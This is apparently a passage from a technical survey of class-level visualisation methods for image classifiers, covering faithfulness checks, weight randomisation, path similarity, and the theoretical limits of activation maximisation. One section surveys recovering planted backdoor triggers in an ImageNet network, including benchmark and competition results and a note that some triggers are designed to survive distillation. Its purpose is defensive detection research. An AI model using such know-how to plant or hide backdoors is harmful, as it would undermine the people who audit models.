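This detail is crucial, as a small calculation with gradient matching shows. Suppose each picture has two features, the amounts of the class object and the trigger, in that order. In the data with the trigger, 90% of the pictures labelled as the target class are $(1, 0)$ and 10% are $(0, 1)$. In the clean data, all of them are $(1, 0)$. The score is a weighted sum of the two features, and the loss is the one from the earlier two-pixel example. The table gives the trigger's share of the gradient that the synthetic image has to match.

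| Weights | Data with the trigger | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, (0, 0) | 10% | 0% |
| Backdoored, (3, 6) | 0.6% | 0% |

The trigger is most visible in the case without a backdoored model. An image matched in that case would reveal a problem with the training data, but not what any finished model had learned. With backdoored weights and clean data, the trigger is absent even though the model depends on it. With backdoored weights and the original data, the trigger nearly disappears because the model is already confident about the pictures that contain it.

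The calculation covers just the final layer and assumes that one feature responds only to the trigger. In a deep network, the backdoor might also affect the gradients of clean photographs, so a trace of the trigger could appear in the representation set. One could test this by computing representation sets for a backdoored network and a clean one from the same clean photographs. If the trigger appeared only in the backdoored network's set, it would have to come from that network.

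A trigger in the training data may not survive distillation. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, Chung et al. report that earlier studies had shown distillation can counteract backdoor risks in the original training images. Chung et al. also show that some triggers can be designed to survive it. A distilled image without a trigger is therefore weak evidence that the data or the model is clean.

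### Twelve triggers in one ImageNet network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic comparison of trigger recovery in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained one ImageNet ResNet50 to respond to twelve triggers, which they call trojans. The triggers are of three types, and each has its own target class.

| Type | What has to appear in the picture | Example | How often it works |
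|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small inserted image | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The colours and texture of another image | Jaguar fur → "vizsla" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An ordinary object in the scene | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers work only on pictures of one class. A green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan. After training, the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 2.9 percentage points lower, so testing it on a normal test set would have given little sign of the triggers.

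Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of synthesising images that might reveal the triggers:

- Four were versions of activation maximisation. They optimised either the target class score or ten hidden units that strongly affect it, and they used two different image parametrisations.
- TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties on the recovered pattern.
- Adversarial patches are small images optimised to cause the target prediction when pasted onto other pictures.
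- Two methods produced such patches with an image generator, by adjusting either its internal values or its weights.
- SNAFUE uses natural images. It looks for those that resemble synthetic patches in the network's features, then keeps the ones that best fool the network.

The researchers used each method to produce 100 images per trigger and kept the ten with the best loss. For each set of ten, 100 people picked the trigger they thought it showed from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group judged each method, and another group judged the images from all nine methods together. The researchers also ran the same test automatically with CLIP.

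Activation maximisation of the class score was among the best methods with a CPPN and among the worst with the Fourier parametrisation. A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so the optimiser changes the network's weights instead of the pixels. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same classifier and target scores, and neither needed photographs. Poor results with one parametrisation therefore don't show that the class score lacks information about the trigger, since the CPPN images revealed the triggers better than the Fourier images did using the same score.

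Optimising hidden units worked less well than optimising the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents a trigger across several units, and that many of the selected units respond to irrelevant features. TABOR also did poorly. Its developers had recovered triggers of a few pixels but struggled with larger ones, and the patches in this benchmark cover about 8% of the image.

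The two generator methods and SNAFUE were also among the best, but the best single method averaged only 49% correct. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't recognise the trigger, this means they recognised it about 42% of the time. Using the images from all nine methods together gave the highest average, though the lead was not statistically significant. No method succeeded on style triggers.

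Recognising a trigger in a list is easier than naming it unprompted, and a vague resemblance may be enough to rule out the seven alternatives. But the participants were not experts and saw only ten images per trigger. The test measures how useful the images are to non-experts, which depends on both how faithful the images are and how easy they are to read.

CLIP did worse than people, and the researchers recommend human judges for now. Its scores are also not fully comparable between methods. For most methods, the researchers averaged CLIP's confidence in the right answer over all ten images, but for the hidden units they used only the image about which CLIP was most confident.

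Casper and colleagues also tested 16 local methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. The methods only had to mark where the trigger was, but most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. So synthesised images can reveal something that local explanations miss, even when the local methods have better data.

### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used the same network. Entrants had to beat the 49% record with ten images or captions for each of the twelve triggers. In a second challenge, they had to name four secret triggers "by any means necessary".

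*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries in detail. Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is the closest to plain activation maximisation. It optimises pixels directly with a weak image prior and rewards differences between the images. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to hide the triggers behind stronger natural features of the class. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the problem was still visible in their results.

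The toy classifier shows how this can happen. A sticker covering 1% of the frame is enough to add the full 4 points, so the image with the highest bee score is 1% sticker and 99% stripes. It scores 11.92, compared with 8 for stripes alone. The sticker provides a third of the score, but a viewer could easily overlook it, and a blur or a coarse parametrisation might remove it.

Two other entries deal with this by penalising resemblance to the target class. FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, optimises a patch with this penalty, describes the patch in words using CLIP, and makes it more realistic with a diffusion model. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to produce patches and also compares the backdoored network's predictions with those of a clean one.

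TextCAVs, by Nicolson, produces words instead of images. It turns the name of a concept into a direction in the network's features and measures how strongly the class score changes as the features move in that direction. The concepts at the top of its list matter much more to the backdoored network than to a clean one.

RFLA-Gen2 came first with a new record in the official ranking in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. This order may partly reflect the choice of triggers. In *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the organisers said they expected strong image priors to help because people can recognise the triggers. Prototype Generation deliberately avoids such priors so that its images are not misleadingly recognisable, which earns it little credit on this benchmark.

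Five entries guessed the secret triggers, including one that used SNAFUE.

| Secret trigger and target class | How often it works | Correct guesses out of five | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → "lawn mower" | 24.2% | 5 | None |
| Carrot → "drum" | 32.2% | 3 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair → "coho salmon" | 17.6% | 4 | White dog |
| Potted plant → "punching bag" | 40.0% | 3 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

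These results are impressive because the entrants had no list of options and the triggers were fairly weak. The weakest trigger was not the hardest to find. Only RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four, and both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to establish that this comparison explains their success, but it should help to separate a planted trigger from everything else the class score depends on.

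The competition counts any guess other than the planted trigger as an error, but some of these guesses may still describe the network correctly. Boxing gloves could plausibly raise the score for "punching bag", as could something barrel-shaped for "drum". For someone looking for natural shortcuts, the boxing gloves might be a more useful finding than the planted trigger. Testing the network on photographs of gloves without a punching bag would show whether the gloves raise the score.

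### Comparing the three kinds of class picture

None of these experiments compares activation maximisation, representation sets and class-wise patterns on the same backdoored network. Zhao and colleagues' patterns and the activation-maximisation images come from networks trained on different data with triggers of different sizes. The pattern search uses pictures of other classes, while activation maximisation of a class score needs no photographs. The researchers also measured success differently, by predictive power in one case and by human choices in the other. The close matches on CIFAR-10 and the 49% result on ImageNet therefore don't show that class-wise patterns are better at finding triggers.

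The 2023 benchmark allows comparisons between its own methods, though the patch methods also used source pictures. The competition is less controlled because some entries used a clean network and others did not. Researchers could compare all three kinds of class picture by running each method on the benchmark's network with the same clean photographs and judging the images with the same survey.

### From planted triggers to natural shortcuts

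A method that finds planted triggers may not find natural shortcuts. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, which could make the trigger much easier to find than a real flaw. Huang and colleagues' results support this, since their networks needed far less of a picture to recognise a trigger than an object.

Changing the toy car picture's label to "bee" requires flower petals over more than a third of the frame, stripes over 12.5%, or the sticker over 0.25%. A search for the smallest sufficient pattern would therefore find the sticker in the backdoored classifier and stripes in the clean one. It would miss the petals in both, even though they provide three quarters of a typical bee photograph's score.

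The other techniques that helped in the competition have similar problems. A penalty on resemblance to the target class could remove the flowers, because most bee photographs contain them. Comparing the network with a clean one requires a network without the shortcut, but other networks trained on the same photographs have probably learned it too. All four of Neuhaus and colleagues' ImageNet models made the mistake with bird feeders.

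Activation maximisation may show natural shortcuts more readily than triggers, because a shortcut can be one of the strong features that hide a trigger. For example, the arms in the dumbbell pictures appeared without any special effort to find them. Casper and colleagues accept that a method's failure on their benchmark may not be strong evidence against it.

The natural-feature triggers are the closest to real shortcuts because they are ordinary objects and change the prediction in only 18% to 43% of cases. For every patch and natural-feature trigger, at least one method in the benchmark or the competition helped people identify it. This is encouraging for finding objects that a network wrongly associates with a class, such as bird feeders. But real shortcuts may be harder to notice than planted triggers when they look as if they belong in the picture, as a flower does next to a bee. A fork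 stands out in a picture of a cicada because the two are unrelated.

Style triggers worked in at least 82% of cases, more often than any of the natural objects, yet people could not reliably identify them. Evidently, a feature can strongly affect the prediction without being recognisable in a class picture. This is a concern for shortcuts that have no clear outline. For example, if one hospital's scanner slightly tints all its pictures and that hospital treats most of the patients with a disease, a classifier could learn the tint.

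## How networks process optimised images and natural images

Experiments with planted triggers test whether people can find a known feature in a class picture, but not whether the network processes that picture as it processes photographs of the class. An optimised image of a bee could raise the bee score through units that photographs of bees hardly activate, which would make it a poor guide to how the network recognises real bees. Geirhos and colleagues developed a check for this and proved limits on what anyone can infer from a function's maximum.

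### Two meanings of "unreliable"

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. A unit can be any single output inside the network, including a class score. They also give a formal version:

$$\exists\, u, v \in \mathcal{U}: \quad m(u) = m(v) \;\text{ and }\; u \not\sim v.$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all units, $m(u)$ is the picture method $m$ produces for unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ means units $u$ and $v$ behave the same way.

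The formula reverses the verbal definition, which concerns units that behave alike but have different pictures. The formula instead concerns units that have the same picture but behave differently, so it matters when inferring a unit's behaviour from its picture. The verbal definition matters when someone concludes from two different pictures that the networks treat photographs differently. The verbal definition is also very strict, because two networks can agree on every photograph and still differ on other inputs. Their optimised images could then differ even though each is accurate for its own network.

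After Geirhos and colleagues altered networks, the networks' visualisations no longer reflected their behaviour on natural images. The check tests whether an ordinary network has a similar mismatch.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of one class should activate some of the same units, because they share features such as paws or wings. A good synthetic image of the class should activate those units too.

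1. Generate several visualisations of a class score.
2. Run them and a set of photographs through the network, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for pairs of photographs from the same class. The average, $s_{\text{same}}$, is the ceiling.
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from different classes. The average, $s_{\text{diff}}$, is the floor.
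5. Measure the similarity between the visualisations and photographs of their class, $s_{\text{vis}}$, and rescale it:

$$\text{path similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The toy bee classifier can serve as a one-layer example, where its four features are the activations and cosine measures similarity. The table compares several images with the typical bee photograph ($s = 0.1$, $p = 0.8$). The second bee photograph has $s = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, and the floor is the average similarity for a hummingbird among flowers ($h = 0.3$, $p = 0.6$) and a car.

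| Image | Cosine | Path similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Second bee photograph (ceiling) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Hummingbird and car photographs (floor) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Frame full of stripes | 0.12 | −0.59 |
| Frame full of petals | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The image filled with stripes has the highest possible bee score but clearly fails the check, while the image filled with petals passes without containing a bee. Both results are reasonable if the check is meant to show how the classifier handles a typical bee photograph, but the failed check does not refute the claim that stripes raise the bee score most.

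Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, using Olah and colleagues' visualisation method. They chose ten classes at random, generated ten visualisations for each, and used validation photographs that the network had classified correctly. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample.

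The main measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their sizes. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same result. None of the three changes if all the activations in a layer grow by the same factor, so the unusually large activations that optimised images produce would not by themselves lower the similarity.

Path similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, photographs of a class resembled the class's visualisations about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. Similarity rose in the last third.

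The low values in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because a useful synthetic image can have different edges and colours from a photograph. The middle layers matter more, since Olah and colleagues had described some of the units there as detectors of object parts. The rise in the last layers is limited evidence of similar processing, because the optimiser raised the class score directly, so the layers closest to that score had to respond somewhat as they do to the class. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that similar activations in late layers can result from different paths through the network.

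### Other reasons for low similarity

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network, and they accept that other networks might give different results. The low similarity between how the network processes optimised and natural images could also have causes that matter less for an explanation.

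Networks might process any unusual image differently from ImageNet photographs, not just visualisations. To test this, the ceiling and floor were recomputed with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class pairs from these collections were still processed much more similarly than visualisations and ImageNet photographs were.

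This control is weaker than it seems because it compares NINCO photographs with each other, not with ImageNet photographs. A network can process two unusual images alike but process both differently from ordinary ones. A closer control would compare drawings of bees with photographs of bees. If the network labelled the drawings correctly but their path similarity to the photographs was near zero in the middle layers, a low value for an optimised image would be weaker evidence against using that image to explain the network.

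The position of features also affects the measure. The largest layer in Inception-V1 has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 filters at each of 112 by 112 positions. Two images with the same petals in different places can therefore have quite different activations. Photographs vary in layout too, but many have the subject near the centre, whereas optimised images often repeat a feature across the frame. Averaging each filter's activations over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

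Shared backgrounds could also affect the similarity ceiling. If most photographs of a class contain sky, the sky raises the ceiling even if the class score doesn't depend on it. An optimised image without sky would then have lower similarity because it omits something irrelevant to the prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares activations layer by layer to evaluate local explanations. It uses similarity to measure how close the internal activations stay to their original values, and a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on them.

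An image can also pass the check and still mislead, so Geirhos and colleagues regard the check as necessary but not sufficient. They describe a unit that responds only to grass, in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum reveals about other inputs

The theorems address a more general question: how well can someone predict a network's response to a new image from the images that produce its highest and lowest responses? In the formal set-up, an image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the function $f$ gives each image a value between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation provides

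$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}),$$

the inputs with the lowest and highest values, together with those values. This is more than activation maximisation usually delivers, since its search can stop at a lower peak. The user then applies a decoder $D$, which is any rule for turning these four items into a prediction of $f$ at every input.

Always guessing the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ gives an error of at most half the range. Theorem 1 proves that, for several broad families of functions, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every $f$ in the family, there is another function $f'$ in the family with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

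$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Two functions of one variable show why. Let $x$ be the share of the frame covered by petals, and let two classifiers have the rescaled scores

$$f(x) = 0.2x + 1.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad g(x) = 1.8x - 1.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

| Petals $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
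| $g(x)$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

Activation maximisation produces a frame full of petals for both classifiers. But when petals cover half the frame, one classifier's score is near its minimum and the other's is near its maximum, so any single prediction of the score for that picture is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. In their proof, Geirhos and colleagues use similar functions with flat sections, which widen the gap between the scores to the full range.

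The analysis is repeated with stronger assumptions about the function. In the table, "piecewise linear" means made of straight pieces, as in a ReLU network, and a "convex" function never rises above the straight line segment joining any two points on its graph.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its values? | Can the user tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
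|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network (even one that minimises its expected training loss), piecewise linear or monotonic | No; the error can be half the range | No |
| It is convex | No; the error can be at least a quarter of the range | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | Not in general | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
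| It is linear plus a constant with one input, or constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

The slope limit is the easiest assumption to picture. If a function of one variable rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, that value could be anything from 0 to 1.

The negative result for linear functions depends on how the input is limited. The earlier classifier that subtracts noise was also linear, but its optimised image revealed its weights exactly because the limit on its input was different. When each input must lie between 0 and 1, the functions $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$ and $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$ both have their maximum at $(1, 0)$ and their minimum at $(0, 1)$, even though they give 0.9 and 0.1 at $(1, 1)$. The optimised image therefore shows only the sign of each weight. If the inputs can be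 negative and the limit is on the length of the input vector, the optimised images are $(0.99, -0.11)$ and $(0.11, -0.99)$, which also show the weights' relative sizes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on the input can help with linear functions in this way.

People can still make correct predictions from optimised images of a particular network. These theorems imply only that the same way of predicting would fail for some other function with the same maximum and minimum. They don't show that optimised images usually mislead, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces functions like the ones in their proofs.

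Geirhos and colleagues also extend the argument to the photographs that activate a unit most. A completely unconstrained function could behave arbitrarily between any finite set of test images. Researchers draw conclusions from test photographs by assuming that a trained network treats similar images similarly. The theorems show that interpreting an optimised image requires a similar assumption, and the path-similarity check gives a reason to doubt that assumption for the visualisations in Inception-V1.

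*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image generators, illustrates how little a feature's maximum activation reveals about its ordinary behaviour. It records how often a feature is among the most active at each step of image generation, and how strongly an optimised image can activate it. For one feature, the strongest visualisation came from a step at which the feature was less often active.

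### Exploration and added assumptions

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and recommend always pairing the visualisations with other evidence such as photographs. The visualisations of dumbbells with arms were useful for forming a hypothesis.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) combines feature visualisation, which helps isolate what activates a feature, with photographs, which show how the feature behaves on real data. It samples the photographs at random from ten activation ranges between zero and the feature's highest recorded value, so they cover the intermediate values that a maximum leaves out. A single photograph half covered with petals would distinguish $f$ from $g$. This is a good answer to the theorems in practice, though most of the confirmation then comes from the photographs.

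Another response is to build networks whose structure makes the maximum more informative. Geirhos and colleagues looked for early evidence that this could work in 84 units of Inception-V1, for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could interpret the optimised images. Starting from photographs, they raised each unit's activation and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier to interpret (correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability). But how far the whole search strayed from a straight line had no detectable relation to interpretability (correlation of 0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't yet show that training a network to be more linear would help.

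### Methods that stay closer to photographs

The most direct reply is a method whose images pass the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever raises a class score, while a penalty keeps the activations in an earlier layer $\ell$ close to those of the photograph:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; S_c(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|.$$

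The same random crop and noise $\tau$ apply to both images, so the comparison remains fair at each step.

The experiment again used Inception-V1 and measured similarity with the Pearson correlation. For each of five values of $\lambda$, it produced 1,751 images from correctly classified photographs in 50 classes. It excluded comparisons between each image and its own starting photograph because their similarity would have been trivially high. On average, the optimised images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. With $\lambda = 0$, the optimised images drifted towards ordinary feature visualisations. Very strong penalties gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, so an intermediate value worked best.

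This shows that an optimiser can raise a class score without an image generator while keeping activations within their usual range. However, the method's design explains part of this success, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty directly favours natural activations in one layer. The resulting image is also a local explanation because it exaggerates one photograph, so learning about the class would require many such images.

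A similarity above the ceiling also does not show that an image is natural, because the measure increases with closeness to the class's average activations. In the earlier class with two kinds of member, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, two randomly chosen members have an average cosine of 0.5. The blend $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with every member, even though no real member contains both features. *Feature Accentuation* itself cautions that realistic images are not automatically good explanations, and that revealing a spurious feature may require moving away from the original photograph.

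No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the check on the newer methods for class pictures. VITAL is the obvious candidate because it matches activations to those of photographs, but Görgün and colleagues compare activations only in the network's second-to-last layer. Similarity had already risen in the last layers for the older visualisations, so this comparison doesn't show whether the network processes VITAL's images like photographs in its middle layers. VITAL might still fail the check, because it matches each channel's sorted responses, while the check compares responses position by position.

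### Representation sets and class-wise patterns

Geirhos and colleagues did not test representation sets or class-wise patterns, and no one else appears to have run the check on either. How far the criticism applies to each therefore depends on what it is supposed to explain.

The formal definition of unreliability applies to a representation set, but the theorems don't apply directly, because the set's images don't maximise a score. Linear Gradient Matching never uses the finished classifier, so two classifiers with the same backbone and training photographs get the same images even if they behave differently. The images are therefore unreliable, by that definition, as explanations of a finished classifier, though this doesn't affect their value as training data.

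Distilled images could score high or low on the check. Gradient matching favours averages of features, and a blend can score above the ceiling. But Linear Gradient Matching's images for DINO-v2 tended to lie at the edge of their class's cluster, which would lower their similarity to photographs. Running the check at several stages of training would be more informative than running it once. Yang and colleagues found that distilled images mostly reflect what a network learns early in training, so they might be more similar to photographs in a partly trained network than in the finished one.

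A picture with a class-wise pattern is a different case, because 95% or more of it can still be a photograph of another class. Its activations in the early and middle layers will probably resemble that photograph's, so low similarity to photographs of bees would be unsurprising. Low similarity also wouldn't undermine the claim that the pattern is enough to change the prediction, which Zhao and colleagues tested directly on pictures of other classes.

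The criticism matters more for the claim that photographic canvases keep the search in regions the network has learned well. A modified check could test this claim by measuring how the pattern changes each layer's activations and comparing that change with the average difference in activations between photographs of the target class and the original class. If patterns from photographs produced much more natural changes than patterns from a learned canvas, this would support the claim well. If both produced equally unnatural changes, the recognisable shapes in the photographic patterns would reveal little about how the network recognises the class.

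## Tests of faithfulness and what each one measures

Activation maximisation searches for the image with the highest class score, so it should beat a distilled image or a class-wise pattern when someone compares class scores. If $x^*$ maximises $S_c$ over a set $X$ of allowed images, then

$$S_c(x^*) \ge S_c(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in X,$$

and this is true before anyone runs an experiment. The other two methods have the same kind of advantage. Representation sets should win on the accuracy of a network trained on them, because the two-level objective measures exactly that and gradient matching is a cheaper substitute for it. Class-wise patterns should win at turning other pictures into the class.

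A method's success on its own objective is therefore weak evidence that it explains the classifier better than its rivals. Failure would be more informative. If a distilled image had a higher bee score than the activation-maximisation image, the search for the highest score probably got stuck, or its image prior ruled out higher-scoring images. Success can still be informative about a method on its own. For example, if a pattern works on test pictures that the search never used, its effect isn't limited to the pictures it was fitted to.

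Measures of realism have the same problem. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with a learned image prior from their comparison because such methods would inevitably do better on realism. This was sensible, but MACO also takes its wave magnitudes from photographs, which gives it a smaller advantage of the same kind.

Changing the objective doesn't remove the circularity. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that an image can strongly activate a hidden feature that contributes little to the model's prediction. They instead choose example images by relevance, the share of the prediction they attribute to the feature. These examples are closer to what the model uses, but they would score best on a test of relevance because they were chosen for it. A fair comparison needs tests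 that none of the competing methods optimises.

### Editing real photographs

If a class picture for "bee" shows petals, a researcher can remove the flowers from bee photographs that weren't used to make the picture and measure how far the bee score falls. The reverse test adds petals to photographs of other things and checks whether the bee score rises.

Each edit needs a control, because a clumsy edit can lower the score by itself. If the flower covers 40% of the frame and the researcher replaces it with foliage, the control replaces an equally large part of the background in the same way. The effect of the flower over $N$ photographs is then

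$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[S_{\text{bee}}\big(x_i^{\text{control}}\big) - S_{\text{bee}}\big(x_i^{\text{edited}}\big)\Big].$$

This test has the advantage of measuring how the classifier depends on a feature in the sort of pictures it normally handles. It also works regardless of which method produced the class picture or how realistic that picture looks.

The main weakness is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. Removing a flower also removes its colour, its outline and some of the contrast around the bee. If the score falls, the cause may not be the petals as such, and editing colour and shape separately would help to identify it. Filling the gap with an image generator makes the edit look better, but the generator may add other features that affect the score. Photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, like those Neuhaus and colleagues collected, need no editing,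 but they differ from ordinary hummingbird photographs in more than the missing bird.

Removing a feature that matters can also leave the label unchanged, because another feature is enough to produce it. Recording the class score as well as the label reveals some of these cases, and removing both features together reveals more. A large effect from removing a feature doesn't prove that the feature belongs to the class, as the noise-subtracting classifier showed.

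### Randomising the weights

A picture that explains a trained network should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down towards the input, and recomputed the explanation at each stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

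Some popular methods failed badly, including guided backpropagation. This version of the pixel gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network, and it produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. The plain gradient changed, as it should. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, produces maps very similar to those of some explanation methods.

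People looking at the maps would have missed some of the changes. For an Inception v3 network and a photograph of a junco, two methods still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The ranking of the pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But when the signs of the values were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline came from the photograph, and it hid the change in the map's meaning.

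Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. An explanation that is the same for such a network as for one trained on the true labels can't reflect the relation between images and labels.

These experiments used maps of single photographs, but the tests apply to any explanation method and distinguish fairly well between the methods for making class pictures. Linear Gradient Matching never uses the finished probe, so randomising that probe leaves its images unchanged. Shuffling the labels would change them, because the labels determine which photographs the images summarise. Randomising only the final layer would also leave the pictures from the standard version of VITAL unchanged. Activation maximisation should pass easily, since every step uses the classifier's weights.

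Passing the test means little, however, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of coloured squares would also pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the result also depends on the data distribution, so it shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods.

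For class pictures, the starting material can also make the result hard to interpret. A mask chosen by a random network may still show part of a bee if the canvas is a photograph of one, and a diffusion model can still draw a realistic scene for a random classifier. The comparison should therefore be based on which pixels the mask selects or what the scene contains, not on whether the result looks recognisable.

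### Classifiers with different rules

A random network is very different from a trained one, so distinguishing two good classifiers that learned different rules from the same photographs is a harder and more useful test. The ordinary and retrained classifiers that Carnemolla and colleagues built for Waterbirds would be suitable, because the large gap between their worst-group accuracies shows that one depends on backgrounds much more than the other.

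The test could run as follows.

1. Confirm that the classifiers use different rules by testing them on photographs where the rules disagree, such as water birds on land.
2. Compute class pictures for both with identical settings.
3. Give people the pictures in unlabelled pairs, one from each classifier, and ask which came from the classifier that relies more on backgrounds.

A person who guesses on ten independent pairs gets at least nine right only about 1% of the time. If people do much better than guessing, the pictures contain information about the rule. A method would fail this test if its pictures only summarised the photographs, which were the same for both classifiers, or if they depended only on its image prior.

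It is hard to find classifiers whose rules are known well enough. Retraining can change more than the dependence on backgrounds, and people may pick up on some other difference, so they should also say what they saw. A planted trigger gives a more certain answer, but it creates a much cruder difference than most natural rules do.

### New starting points

Repeating the optimisation from new starting points takes little compute and shows which details are accidents of one run. If eight out of ten bee pictures contain flowers, the flowers are probably not an accident. A flower that appears in only one picture might be, although that picture could also show a less common way to get a high score.

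If none of the pictures from ten runs contains a flower, the search may sometimes find flowers all the same. A method that produced them in 26% of its runs would still give ten pictures without one about 5% of the time.

Explanations can be stable across runs without being faithful. An image generator that always draws bees on flowers will produce flowers in every run, whether or not the classifier responds to them. Pictures that vary between runs can also be faithful, as when produce and storefronts both raise a grocery-store score. The final class scores help to interpret these differences. If two runs end at different pictures with almost the same score, the classifier probably responds to either set of features. If one score is much lower, the optimisation may have got stuck in that run.

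*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) optimised class pictures, including one for "bee", on three ImageNet classifiers and found that the pictures stayed broadly stable when the regularisation strength changed. This suggests that the pictures don't depend heavily on that setting, but it is weaker evidence that they would be stable across random starts, because the test varied the penalty and not the starting point.

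### Asking people to predict the model

People can't judge faithfulness by looking at a picture, but they can use the picture to predict what the model will do, and the model then supplies the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way, as

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}),$$

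measured on inputs that people haven't seen.

The best-known experiments compare optimised images with photographs that strongly activate the same unit. In the first lab experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten participants chose which of two new photographs strongly activated a feature map of an Inception-V1 network. With optimised images made by Olah and colleagues' method as a reference, participants were right 82% of the time. With photographs as a reference, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference, they did little better than guessing. A further experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimised images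 and 73% for photographs.

The optimised images helped a lot, but the reference photographs helped more. The reference photographs had an advantage because the right answers were also photographs with very high activation, so the two shared backgrounds and other things that accompany the feature. Someone could choose the right photograph by its grass even if the unit responded only to dogs. This is a mild version of the circularity in the methods' own objectives.

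Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task that makes this shortcut harder. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. This task comes closer to testing causal understanding, because both copies show the same scene.

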